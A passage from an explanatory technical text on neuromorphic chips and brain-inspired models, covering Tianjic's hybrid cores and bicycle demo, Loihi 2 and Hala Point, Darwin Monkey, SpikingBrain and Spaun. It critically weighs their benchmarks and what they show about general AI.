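
### A signal's path through a core

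Tianjic has 156 cores. Each has five blocks, which the designers named after parts of a nerve cell or its connections. A signal passes through them in this order:

1. The *axon* stores what comes in. In ANN mode it holds numbers, and its memory splits into two halves so that one can fill while the core works on the other. In SNN mode the same memory keeps a record of recent spikes.
2. The *synapse* memory supplies the weights.
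3. The *dendrite* multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. If it only has to deal with the latest spikes, it skips the multiplication, and if no spike has arrived, it skips the addition too.
4. The *soma* decides what to send. In ANN mode it adds a constant and looks up the activation in a table. In SNN mode it applies the leak, compares the charge with the threshold, and fires and resets if the charge is high enough.
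5. The *router* sends a packet to the next core. An ANN packet contains an 8-bit number. An SNN packet needs only an address, because its arrival is the spike.

Both kinds of network share the synapse memory, the dendrite and the router. This is possible because both compute weighted sums. Engineers can set the axon and the soma to ANN or SNN mode separately, which gives four kinds of core:

| Axon mode | Soma mode | Core receives | Core sends |
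|---|---|---|---|
| ANN | ANN | Numbers | Numbers |
| SNN | SNN | Spikes | Spikes |
| ANN | SNN | Numbers | Spikes |
| SNN | ANN | Spikes | Numbers |

Two kinds of Tianjic core convert signals between artificial and spiking neural networks as they compute, without a separate converter. Engineers choose each core's mode before the chip starts, and the modes then stay fixed.

Running both kinds of network on the same cores saves a lot of space. Pei and colleagues put the area of Tianjic's cores at 10.5 square millimetres, compared with 10.2 and 10.0 for versions that run only one kind. Supporting both therefore takes about 3% more area than the larger of these versions, whereas two separate sets of cores would take about twice the area. Deng also favoured one chip because, with separate ANN and SNN chips, the designer has to fix the ratio between them in advance and programmers have to manage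 two kinds of chip with different languages.

Each core has 256 neurons, and each neuron takes 256 inputs. This gives the chip's size:

$$156 \times 256 = 39{,}936 \text{ neurons}, \qquad 39{,}936 \times 256 = 10{,}223{,}616 \text{ synapses}.$$

Pei and colleagues round these to 40,000 and 10 million. TrueNorth has 26 times as many neurons, but about 30 times the area. The synapse count makes the chip look a little better than it is, because it includes connections that share weights. A core has 65,536 synapses, and giving each its own 8-bit weight would take 64 kilobytes. The whole core has only about 22 kilobytes of memory, so many synapses have to share weights.

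The dendrite has 16 multipliers, so it handles the 256 neurons in 16 groups. In every clock cycle, it multiplies one input by the weights of 16 neurons. Processing 256 inputs for all 16 groups takes 4,096 cycles. With communication, a full round takes 5,050 cycles, or 16.8 microseconds at the chip's usual speed of 300 MHz.

### Turning numbers into spikes and back

A Tianjic core can be set to take numbers and send spikes, but this setting doesn't specify which spikes should represent which number. Wang and colleagues worked out how to run four common methods of encoding numbers as spikes on Tianjic.

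*Probabilistic sampling* turns numbers into spikes. To send 0.6, for example, the soma holds 0.6 as its charge and compares it with a new random threshold between 0 and 1 at every step. It fires whenever the charge is higher, which happens on about six steps in ten. *Temporal accumulation* turns spikes into numbers. The axon counts the spikes that arrive over a fixed number of steps, so if six arrive in ten steps, the core works with the number 6. Sending numbers as spikes loses information, because the count over ten steps can take only eleven values and by chance could easily have been 5 or 7. Using more steps improves the precision but takes longer.

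An *encoding layer* also turns numbers into spikes. It computes weighted sums of the numbers, then adds these sums to the neurons' charge at every step until the neurons fire. *Spatial expansion* turns spikes into a still image by laying out the spikes from successive steps side by side. With ten steps the image is ten times as large, so the ANN that receives it needs more cores.

Wang and colleagues tested eight small hybrid networks on handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy on Tianjic was within 0.15 percentage points of their accuracy on an NVIDIA GPU. Tianjic took about 0.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 to 14 for the GPU, and used less power, averaging under 400 milliwatts. These networks are far too small to use a GPU's full capacity, so the difference in speed would probably shrink if the GPU could process many images at once.

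The original GPU comparison by Pei and colleagues has the same weakness, because the GPU again handled one item at a time. They report that Tianjic processed between 1.6 and about 100 times as many items per second as the GPU, and was between 12 and about 10,000 times as energy efficient. The larger networks did not fit on the chip, so the team simulated them. The simulation gave every synapse its own weight and left out the overhead of communication between chips, both of which favour Tianjic.

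### What ANN relays did for a spiking network

Pei and colleagues compared a purely spiking network with a mixed one on handwritten digits. The spiking network identified 84.98% of the digits correctly. When they set some of its cores to pass on numbers instead of spikes, accuracy rose to 96.48%. Both versions used 152 cores, and power rose only from 0.397 to 0.406 watts.

The improvement comes from neurons that need more than 256 inputs. Their inputs have to be spread over several cores, each of which computes part of the sum. Suppose three cores get partial sums of 6, 5 and 4, and every neuron has a threshold of 10. The full sum is 15, so the neuron should fire. But if the cores can only exchange spikes, they send nothing, because no partial sum reaches the threshold. Cores in ANN mode can send the partial sums themselves to another core, which adds them up and fires.

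Mixing the two kinds of signal cut the errors by more than three-quarters with almost no overhead. But the spiking version did badly largely because of Tianjic's input limit, and a chip whose neurons accepted more inputs would have had fewer errors to correct. Pei and colleagues also say that the mixed network inherited its accuracy from the ANN approach. Its advantage over a pure ANN was that it needed much less computation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a mixed network needs less computation, but it gives no evidence that a mixture can do something that neither kind of network could do alone.

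### The bicycle

The bicycle had a camera, a microphone, motion sensors, motors and one Tianjic chip. It kept its balance, rode over a speed bump, obeyed spoken commands, followed a running person and steered around obstacles. Five networks on the chip did this together, at about 400 milliwatts:

| Network | Job | Source of its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (ANN) | Find people and obstacles in a grey image of 70 by 70 pixels | Training before the ride |
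| Continuous attractor network, 480 neurons | Follow the person from frame to frame | Wiring based on a neuroscience model, prepared before the ride |
| Spiking network | Recognise six spoken commands and tell them from noise | Training before the ride |
| Multilayer perceptron (a plain ANN) | Choose a steering angle that keeps the bicycle upright | Training to imitate conventional controllers |
| Neural state machine, 16 neurons (SNN) | Switch the other networks on and off and choose actions | States and transitions chosen by engineers |

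In the attractor network, activity forms a single bump whose position represents the person's position. The bump moves smoothly as the person moves.

The neural state machine made the decisions. It had five states connected by seven transitions: carry out a voice command, look for a person, follow a person, start avoiding an obstacle, and wait until the avoidance is complete. For instance, if the bicycle was following someone and the convolutional network detected an obstacle, the machine went from "follow" to "start avoiding". It then sent a spike to a core that stored trajectories. That core converted the spike into a sequence of target lean angles, and the balance network steered accordingly.

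A programmer could write the same decisions in a few lines of ordinary code. Pei and colleagues used a learning rule to set the weights of the 16 neurons, but they trained the neurons to reproduce a table of states that people had drawn up. The bicycle depended on these human-designed rules to combine its separate skills into sensible behaviour.

The balance network also learned from controllers that people had designed. Engineers had long balanced such machines with controllers that correct an error according to its present size, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change. The team tuned several of these for different speeds and trained one network to copy their outputs. The network took 30 numbers as input, five motion signals from each of six moments, and produced a steering angle. It replaced the separate controllers, but people had already solved the balancing problem when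 they designed and tuned them.

Perception was the most thoroughly learned part, although a conventional ARM processor first rescaled the images and converted the sound into 51 frequency features. All learning took place before the road test, and the weights stayed fixed during it, so the bicycle could not learn from a fall or pick up a new command.

The ride is good evidence for the fourth feature on the list, since several specialised networks worked together in real time. It is very weak evidence of generality, because the team had prepared the bicycle for every task it performed. Self-driving cars of the same period also combined many skills, and few people would have called them generally intelligent. The ride would have been better evidence of generality if the bicycle had learned a seventh command along the way, or worked out how to handle a situation for which it had no state.

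Pei and colleagues seem to recognise this. They present the bicycle as a platform for future experiments, in which researchers could introduce new road conditions, weather, languages and people without warning. They name generalisation, robustness and autonomous learning as issues to examine, all of which are closer to general intelligence than anything in the 2019 test.

### Neuromorphic completeness

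A year later the Tsinghua team asked what a brain-inspired chip must be able to do to run any program. For ordinary computers the standard answer is *Turing completeness*, the ability to carry out any step-by-step procedure that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Programmers can therefore write software without knowing which processor will run it. Many neuromorphic chips have no conventional instructions, and it is unclear whether they are Turing-complete. Most also come with their own software, so a program written for one will not run on another.

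Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *A system hierarchy for brain-inspired computing*, proposed a looser standard called *neuromorphic completeness*. Take any function $f$ that a Turing machine can compute and any permitted error $\varepsilon \ge 0$. A system is neuromorphic-complete if it can always achieve some function $F$ such that

$$\lVert F(x) - f(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every valid input $x$. The definition drops the requirement that the machine follow the steps of the procedure. It only has to produce an answer that is close enough, by any means, including having memorised it. A simple neural network with one hidden layer is not Turing-complete, because it cannot loop or branch, but it is neuromorphic-complete, because a large enough one can approximate any function.

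For example, some networks use an activation function that returns $x$ when $x$ is positive and $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ when it is negative, where $\alpha$ is a constant. A chip that can only compute weighted sums and replace negative numbers with zero cannot compute $e^x$ directly. The team's compiler can replace just $e^x$ with a small network trained to approximate it, and compute the rest exactly. Or it can replace $e^x - 1$, or the whole function. Approximating larger pieces at once saves hardware up to a point, beyond which the hardware needed grows exponentially.

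Memorising an operation takes more space as the number of possible inputs grows, because the chip must store an answer for each one. An operation on two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, so a chip can memorise it without error. An image of 70 by 70 pixels with 256 shades of grey has $256^{4900}$ possible versions, and no machine could store an answer for each. Zhang and colleagues therefore split each network into small operations and approximated those.

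They tried the method on a simulated flock in which every bird keeps its distance from the others, matches its neighbours' speed and heads for the centre. When they replaced the exact square root with approximations that were off by up to 10%, individual birds ended up in different places, but the group still moved like a flock. In a proof or a chain of logical rules, however, one wrong step can ruin the result. The designed structure in a hybrid may therefore need to run with no error, and approximation saves least under that requirement.

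Neuromorphic completeness is useful to programmers but has little bearing on general AI. If somebody knew which function a generally intelligent machine should compute, a complete chip could approximate it, given enough hardware. This supports only the weakest reading of "could lead to", that a hybrid machine could be generally intelligent, which is equally true of a laptop with enough memory. The hard part is finding the function or learning it from experience, and the definition includes no method for doing either.

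The same paper contains a result that counts against the need for new hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran the bicycle's five networks on Tianjic, an NVIDIA GPU and a simulated in-memory chip. With the permitted error set to zero, the networks behaved the same on all three. Tianjic may have been the most practical chip to mount on a bicycle, but whatever intelligence the bicycle had was in its networks, which could run on other hardware.

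### Tianjic's successors

The 2019 chip was the second in a series. *Research on General-Purpose Brain-Inspired Computing Systems* (Qu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, from 2015, as an initial exploration with only six cores. Deng said in 2019 that the team had designed the bicycle's chip for function and would emphasize performance more in the next one. The team also planned to wire hundreds of chips together into a brain-like computer.

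By 2023 Tsinghua University had built 4-chip boards for small devices and 25-chip boards for servers. A 25-chip board has about a million neurons, as many as a single TrueNorth chip. *Heterogeneous Fusion Neuromorphic Computing System* calls the result a platform for exploring models related to general AI "in the future".

TianjicX, the third chip, appeared in *Science Robotics* in June 2022. It can give each network its own share of the cores and running time, and adjust these shares as the tasks change. The team put it in a small robot called Tianjicat, which played the cat in a game of cat and mouse. The robot had to recognise and track sounds, recognise objects, avoid obstacles and decide what to do, all at the same time. According to Tsinghua University, running several networks on TianjicX instead of NVIDIA's Jetson TX2 cut the delay by 98.74% and dynamic power (the part that depends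 on activity) by about half.

A short delay matters a great deal to a robot that has to catch something. But Tsinghua University's *Shi Luping*, a profile of the team's leader, describes Tianjicat as "programmed to play" its game, and its skills are much like the bicycle's. TianjicX can divide its resources more flexibly than its predecessor, which affects when and where a network runs but does not enable the robot to acquire skills that nobody gave it.

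In *Fine spatial-temporal density mapping with optimized approaches for many-core system*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on TianjicX. They spread each layer evenly over the cores and reused memory as soon as it became free, which improved performance by a factor of 1.85 over the usual method of giving each layer its own cores. ResNet-50 is an ordinary ANN, so the gain did not depend on mixing it with an SNN.

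Some of the team's networks come closer to general ability than its chips do. Qu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that recognises places by combining several senses in a hybrid network, and say it copes better than existing systems with changes in light and weather. They also report a hybrid network that reduces *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. This is more relevant to generality than the bicycle is, because a machine that has to keep learning new skills would need to solve that problem. The improvement comes from how the ANN and SNN parts influence each other during learning. A GPU can run both parts, so researchers can pursue the idea without a Tianjic chip.

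## Intel's Loihi 2 and machines with billions of artificial neurons

If general ability comes from having enough neurons, one route to general AI is to build a machine with as many artificial neurons as an animal's brain. Tianjic's 40,000 neurons were far too few to test this idea. Since then, Intel and Zhejiang University have each built a machine with more than a billion. Intel's machine, Hala Point, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 research chips.

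### Neurons that engineers can program

Each neuron on Loihi 2 runs a small program that engineers write in assembly code, the low-level instructions a chip carries out directly, whereas every neuron on TrueNorth follows the same built-in procedure and engineers can only choose its settings. An engineer could, for example, program a Loihi 2 neuron to raise its threshold after each spike, so that it responds strongly to a new signal and less to one that continues. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip as having 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. More elaborate neurons need more memory, so fewer fit on a core.

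The messages between neurons are also more flexible. TrueNorth's spikes are all identical, so a neuron needs many of them to send the number 37. A Loihi 2 neuron can send 37 in one message, which holds a whole number of up to 32 bits. If the number is zero, the neuron sends nothing, so the chip still saves energy when neurons are silent. A *sigma-delta* neuron takes advantage of this by sending only changes in its value. If the value goes from 100 to 100 to 103, it sends 100, then nothing, then 3. Tianjic's cores have separate modes for ANN and SNN signals, whereas Loihi 2 can run both kinds of network with one kind of message.

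### Learning from the timing of spikes

Loihi 2 can also change its weights while it runs, which neither TrueNorth nor the Tianjic bicycle could do. It uses local rules, in which the change to a synapse depends mainly on the two neurons it connects. The idea goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second (Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025).

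A common modern version is *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, it may have helped to cause the spike, so the weight goes up. If it fires shortly afterwards, it cannot have helped, so the weight goes down. With some typical constants, the change in weight is

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} +0.10\,e^{-\Delta t/20} & \text{if the sender fires first} \\ -0.12\,e^{-\Delta t/20} & \text{if the receiver fires first} \end{cases}$$

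where $\Delta t$ is the gap between the two spikes in milliseconds. A chip does not have to store a list of spike times to compute this. Each neuron can keep a single number, its trace, which jumps to 1 when the neuron fires and then decays. Suppose the weight starts at 0.500:

1. At 10 ms the sender fires, and its trace jumps to 1.
2. At 15 ms the receiver fires. The sender's trace has decayed to $e^{-5/20} = 0.779$, so the weight rises by 0.10 × 0.779 = 0.078, to 0.578. The receiver's trace jumps to 1.
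3. At 25 ms the sender fires again. The receiver's trace has decayed to $e^{-10/20} = 0.607$, so the weight falls by 0.12 × 0.607 = 0.073, to 0.505.

On Loihi 2, engineers can choose the learning rule and its constants. They can also add a third signal, such as a reward, so that spike timing affects learning only when the outcome was good.

The rule's weakness is that it only links events that happen close together. It doesn't take into account whether the whole network gave the right answer or, if not, which of a billion synapses caused the error. The usual way of training a language model handles this problem, known as credit assignment, by calculating how each weight affected the error. Shankar and colleagues still count credit assignment among the open challenges for spiking networks, along with learning new things without catastrophic forgetting. On-chip learning is an advance on TrueNorth,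 but nobody has yet shown that local rules can teach a large network a wide range of skills.

### The large machines

Intel (2024) announced Hala Point, which it called the world's largest neuromorphic system. The machine, which is the size of a microwave oven, went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where researchers planned to use it for problems in device physics, computer architecture and informatics. Intel also hoped such machines would one day run language models that learn continuously from new data.

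Intel reports that Hala Point can perform 20 quadrillion operations per second, and more than 15 trillion per second for each watt. The test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons and received random noise as input, so the test measured only the hardware's speed and energy efficiency. Intel also says the machine can process 380 trillion synapses per second. Counting each synapse as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, gives only 0.76 quadrillion operations per second, about a twenty-sixth of the headline figure. Presumably Intel counted all the operations that a full network would have needed. The chips could skip most of them because the team had removed nine-tenths of the connections and only a tenth of the neurons were active at a time. Counting skipped operations is reasonable if the reduced network does its job as well as the full one, but this test cannot show whether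 it does because random noise has no right answer.

Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, in August 2025. According to the university's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025), it has 15 servers, each with 64 Darwin-III chips that can learn while they run. The team has used the machine to simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques at various scales, and to run a "brain-inspired" version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek.

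SpiNNaker 2 instead simulates neurons in software on large numbers of small conventional processors. It is the successor to SpiNNaker, a machine with a million such processors at the University of Manchester. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, the Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes said that researchers use machines of this kind both for AI tasks and for simulating parts of the brain, and that the processors sleep when no spikes arrive.

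A SpiNNaker 2 chip has 152 Arm cores. *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the manufacturer has built 70,000 chips and deployed 12 racks. Those chips have about 10.6 million cores, which could run about 10 billion neurons if each core simulated 1,000 simple neurons, a typical figure for the design. But the company has 30 customers, so no single machine is that large.

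### What a neuron count leaves out

| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 | up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 W |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion | about 1,200 | about 20 W |

Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey's neuron count approaches that of a macaque's brain. A rhesus macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons, so the machine has roughly a third as many. Intel compares Hala Point with an owl's brain or the cortex of a capuchin monkey, but says it did not design the machine to model brains.

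The gap is much wider for synapses, which store most of what a network has learned. Hala Point has one seventy-fifth as many neurons as a human brain, but only about one eight-hundredth as many synapses. Darwin Monkey has more neurons than Hala Point but fewer synapses, so neither machine is larger by both measures.

Neither count measures how the neurons are connected. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which is largely concerned with movement. How a brain connects its neurons clearly matters, but engineers cannot simply copy the connections because, as Rhodes told Scallan, "a lot still isn't understood about the brain".

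The comparison also leaves out learning and experience. Evolution, growth and years of experience set the strengths of a macaque's synapses. A new chip has none of this history, and a billion neurons with random weights can do nothing useful. Testing whether size brings general ability would require comparing small and large versions of the same network, trained in the same way on the same amount of experience. Neither Intel's announcement nor Zhejiang University's describes such a test.

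insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that the researchers behind Darwin Monkey called it the first machine of its kind to have "advanced thinking abilities" as well as sight, hearing, language and the ability to learn. The university describes the machine as a stepping stone towards AGI. Its evidence for reasoning is that the machine runs a DeepSeek model, which can solve mathematical problems and generate text. But DeepSeek's models could already do both on GPUs, after training on enormous amounts of human writing. Running one on Darwin Monkey shows that the machine can support a language model, but it is not evidence that two billion neurons produce reasoning.

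### A language model without matrix multiplication

Abreu and colleagues published a much more detailed account of running a language model on neuromorphic hardware. Language models do most of their arithmetic as matrix multiplication, which computes the weighted sums for a whole layer at once. Unlike GPUs, Loihi 2 isn't built for this, so the team used a model that Zhu, Eshraghian and others had designed in 2024 to avoid matrix multiplication. It has 370 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

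The model's main weights can take only three values, which are zero, a positive number and its negative. A weighted sum then needs only addition and subtraction, with one rescaling at the end. For example, inputs of 3, 5 and 2 with positive, zero and negative weights give 3 − 2 = 1 before rescaling. About 35% of the weights are zero, and Loihi 2 can skip them.

The model also has a different kind of memory. An ordinary language model is a *transformer*, which keeps data about every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. This comparison, called attention, becomes very expensive for long texts. The model on Loihi 2 keeps a fixed set of numbers instead and updates each one separately:

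$$h_t = f_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t)\,n_t$$

Here $h$ is the stored number, $f$ is the fraction of it to keep, and $n$ is a new value. Both $f$ and $n$ are computed from the current token. If $h$ is 0.8, $n$ is 0.2 and $f$ is 0.9, the result is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. This resembles the charge in a leaky neuron, except that the leak changes with the input. This update suits Loihi 2 because each neuron can hold its own number in its core's memory.

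Abreu and colleagues then adapted the model to the chip's whole-number arithmetic. They rounded weights to 8 bits and the signals between units to 16. They replaced an S-shaped function with a small table of stored values. For inverse square roots, they took estimates from another table and refined them five times. They also had to raise the constant used to prevent division by zero, from 0.000001 to 0.001, because the chip would have rounded the smaller number to zero.

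None of this reduced the model's accuracy, which was low to begin with. Across six multiple-choice tests of language and common sense, the adapted model averaged 39.8%, compared with 39.6% for the original. (With 8-bit signals the average would have fallen to 35.4%.) A transformer of the same size scored 41.1%, and Qwen2.5, a transformer with 500 million parameters and better training, scored 51.1%. All of these scores are low, given that guessing would average about 33% (four of the tests usually offer four answers and the other two offer two).

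### Speed and energy against a GPU

Abreu and colleagues compared Loihi 2 with two NVIDIA processors: the Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board for devices such as robots, and the H100, a large one for data centres. Each handled one request at a time. These are the results for texts of 8,000 tokens:

| Model and hardware | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: millijoules per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: millijoules per token |
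|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Llama-style transformer (400M), Jetson | 15.2 | 812 | 2,258 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (500M), Jetson | 15.4 | 839 | 3,861 | 4.4 |
| Original model, H100 | 13.2 | 9,900 | 51,600 | 1.4 |
| Transformer (370M), H100 | 21.3 | 6,800 | 55,400 | 4.3 |

Loihi 2 processes prompt tokens about 160 times as fast as it generates new ones. The chips process a prompt like an assembly line, each working on a different token. During generation, each token has to pass through all the chips before the next can start, so most of the chips are idle but still using power.

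Loihi 2 was almost three times as fast as the Jetson at writing and used half as much energy per token. For reading, the team reports at least twice the speed and about half the energy. That is true against the Llama-style model, but against Qwen2.5 at 8,000 tokens, Loihi 2 was only 1.7 times as fast and used 16% less energy. The H100 did very badly at writing because it was handling a single request, a problem that also affects comparisons with NorthPole. It was much faster than Loihi 2 at reading, and at 8,000 tokens it also used less energy when running the same kind of model.

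In the comparison with the Jetson, the Jetson ran transformers with 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 ran a matrix-free model with coarser weights. The Jetson lacked the software to run the matrix-free model. Some of Loihi 2's advantage must come from the model, because the model's memory stays the same size however long the text gets. Qwen2.5 was also far more accurate, so the result does not show that Loihi 2 needs less energy for equally good answers.

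Abreu and colleagues call their Loihi 2 figures preliminary estimates, but some rest on much more direct evidence than others. They first ran one of the model's 24 blocks on one chip, measured its speed and power, and calculated what 24 chips would do. Then they ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips:

| | Estimate from one chip | Result on 24 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 71.3 tokens/s, 59 mJ per token | 41.5 tokens/s, 405 mJ per token |
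| Reading | 13,965 tokens/s, 2.8 mJ per token | 6,632 tokens/s, 3.7 mJ per token |

The comparison with NVIDIA uses the 24-chip results. The team measured their energy directly and calculated their speed from the measured time per step. Writing took almost seven times as much energy as in the one-chip estimate. The estimate left out communication between chips, which explains part of the slowdown. Abreu and colleagues expect further work to bring the energy down towards the estimate, but they have not shown this.

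The accuracy figures come from a GPU simulating the chip's rounding, although the team found that the chip's outputs closely matched the simulation. The chips did not run the model's first layer, which turns tokens into numbers, or its last, which turns numbers back into tokens. Adding the last layer would take about seven more chips, for a total of 31. At that rate, all of Hala Point could hold a model with about 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable language models. The model was fully trained beforehand, so the experiment did not use Loihi 2's learning rules.

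### SpikingBrain

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead made an existing language model more like a brain. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. They limited attention to about the last 4,000 tokens in half of its layers, and replaced attention in the other half with a fixed-size memory like the one in the Loihi 2 model. They then trained the modified model on another 150 billion tokens, using GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

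The spikes come from rounding the model's signals to whole numbers. For each set of signals, the model computes a threshold from their average size, divides each signal by that threshold and rounds the result. If the signals are 0.1, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.6, their average size is 1.0. With a threshold of half that, 0.5, they become 0, −1, 2 and 5. On a neuromorphic chip, these numbers could travel as spikes, one for each 1 in their binary form. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it would take two spikes over three steps. On a GPU, the model uses the whole numbers directly.

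SpikingBrain's artificial neuron differs a great deal from a biological one. Pan and colleagues removed the leak, and the time steps only encode a number. They had good reason, since the leak and reset make large networks harder to train. But SpikingBrain works at this scale partly because it lacks the memory over time that distinguishes an SNN from an ANN.

The changes also made the model less accurate. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for the original Qwen. Those figures are from before the conversion to spikes, which lowered the average on a set of seven tests by another 1.2 percentage points. A larger version with 76 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for each token, came much closer to Qwen's MMLU score but did not reach it. Pan and colleagues emphasise that they needed only about 2% of the data required to train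 a model from scratch, but SpikingBrain started from Qwen, which had already learned from 18 trillion tokens.

SpikingBrain gains speed on long texts. With a prompt of a million tokens, it began answering 26.5 times faster than Qwen on the same type of GPU. The team extrapolated its figure of more than 100 times for four million tokens. Both gains come from the changes to attention, not from spikes.

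The energy saving from the spikes is hypothetical. Using published figures for the energy of each operation, Pan and colleagues estimate that spikes would cut the energy for arithmetic by 97.7% compared with 16-bit numbers, or 85.2% compared with 8-bit ones. They say this assumes ideal hardware. The estimate also leaves out the energy used to fetch weights from memory. A chip could skip that step only for the 18.4% of signals that are zero. If fetching weights originally took as much energy as the 8-bit arithmetic, spikes would cut the combined energy by about half.

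A later version gives a similar figure. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a newer Qwen model on NVIDIA GPUs and kept more than 95% of its average performance on general tests. In a simulation of a neuromorphic chip, spikes reduced power by 46.5 to 48.1% compared with 8-bit arithmetic. That would be a worthwhile saving on a phone or a robot, but the model's abilities still came from a transformer trained on conventional hardware.

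### The programmes in late 2026

SpiNNaker 2 has become a commercial product, sold by a Dresden company that changed its name from SpiNNcloud to Sparxity in October 2026. The new name drops the reference to spiking neural networks, and the company now presents its racks as a way to make AI models more efficient by skipping unnecessary work. Peddie reports $90 million in funding.

Intel still treats neuromorphic computing as research. *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, included it in a roadmap alongside AI accelerators, quantum computing and several other technologies. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new chip architecture modelled on the brain, possibly a neuromorphic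 one, with the brain's 20 watts as the benchmark. On that schedule, the architecture would arrive between 2036 and 2041. It could make general AI cheaper whenever it arrived, but it would bring general AI sooner only if GPUs had not already produced it by then.

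## Spaun, a designed cognitive model built from spiking neurons

Spaun is a computer model of a brain that can recognise handwritten digits, remember lists, count and complete simple patterns. It has 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons; Hala Point has 460 times as many. Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented Spaun in *Science* in November 2012. Other groups had already run far larger simulations, including a billion-neuron one that Modha worked on. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, Eliasmith (2012) objected that none of these simulations had connected its neurons to a variety of specific behaviours.

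The group designed almost all of Spaun. They decided what parts it should have, what each part should compute and when it should act, and then used software to turn the design into neurons. Spaun is therefore a good test of how much generality designed structure can provide.

### Turning a design into neurons

The software uses the *Neural Engineering Framework*, a three-step method that Eliasmith and Charles Anderson published in 2003. In *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) compares it to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor.

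Step one is to represent a quantity, which can be a single number or a vector (a list of numbers), in a group of neurons. Each neuron has a preferred direction, meaning the kind of value that makes it fire most. Its activity is

$$a_i(x) = G_i\left[\alpha_i\,(e_i \cdot x) + J_i\right]$$

where $x$ is the quantity, $e_i$ the preferred direction, $\alpha_i$ the neuron's sensitivity, $J_i$ a constant background current and $G_i$ the neuron's response to the total current. A weighted sum of the activities recovers the quantity:

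$$\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i$$

The software chooses the decoding weights $d_i$ that make the squared error as small as possible over a set of sample values.

For example, suppose neuron A fires at $100x$ spikes per second when $x$ is positive, neuron B fires at $-100x$ when $x$ is negative, and each is otherwise silent. Adding their firing rates, with decoding weights of 0.01 for A and −0.01 for B, gives $x$. If $x$ is −0.6, A is silent and B fires 60 times per second, so the sum is −0.01 × 60 = −0.6.

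Step two is to compute something with the quantity. The software finds decoding weights for the desired result instead of for $x$ itself. If both weights in the example are 0.01, the same two neurons give the absolute value of $x$. The connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next group then has the weight

$$\omega_{ij} = \alpha_j\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

If neuron $j$ responds more strongly to positive values and has a sensitivity of 50, both connections get a weight of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. More complicated functions need more neurons with more varied responses, and the result is usually approximate.

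Step three is to connect a group back to itself, so that it can hold a value or change it over time. Because the effect of a spike fades with some time constant $\tau$, the feedback has to compute $x + \tau f(x)$ to make $x$ change at a chosen rate $f(x)$. If $f(x)$ is zero, the feedback returns $x$ unchanged and the group acts as a memory. If the feedback returns only 99% of $x$ and $\tau$ is 50 milliseconds, the memory fades with a time constant of 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 seconds. Spaun's working memory fades at about this rate, according to the supplement to *A large-scale model of the functioning brain*.

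In these steps, calculating the decoding weights replaces learning from experience. The calculation uses at most 5,000 sample values for each function and several orders of magnitude less computing than training would.

### Symbols as vectors

Spaun represents each symbol, such as the number two, as a vector. To remember the list "one, two", it has to attach each item to its position, because just adding the two vectors would give the same sum as for "two, one". Systems that combine symbols this way are called vector-symbolic architectures. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) defines them as having a way to multiply two vectors into a third, and an approximate inverse that recovers one of the originals.

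Spaun multiplies, or *binds*, vectors by circular convolution. For vectors $a$ and $b$ with $n$ numbers each, numbered from 0, the result is

$$(a \circledast b)_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} a_j\, b_{(k-j) \bmod n}$$

Binding (1, 2, 3) with (0, 1, 0) gives

- 1×0 + 2×0 + 3×1 = 3,
- 1×1 + 2×0 + 3×0 = 1, and
- 1×0 + 2×1 + 3×0 = 2,

so the result is (3, 1, 2). Every number has moved one place to the right, and the last has wrapped round to the front.

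To reverse this, or *unbind*, Spaun binds the result with an inverse of the second vector. The usual inverse keeps the first number in place and reverses the order of the rest, so (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1). Binding (3, 1, 2) with (0, 0, 1) moves every number one place to the left and recovers (1, 2, 3).

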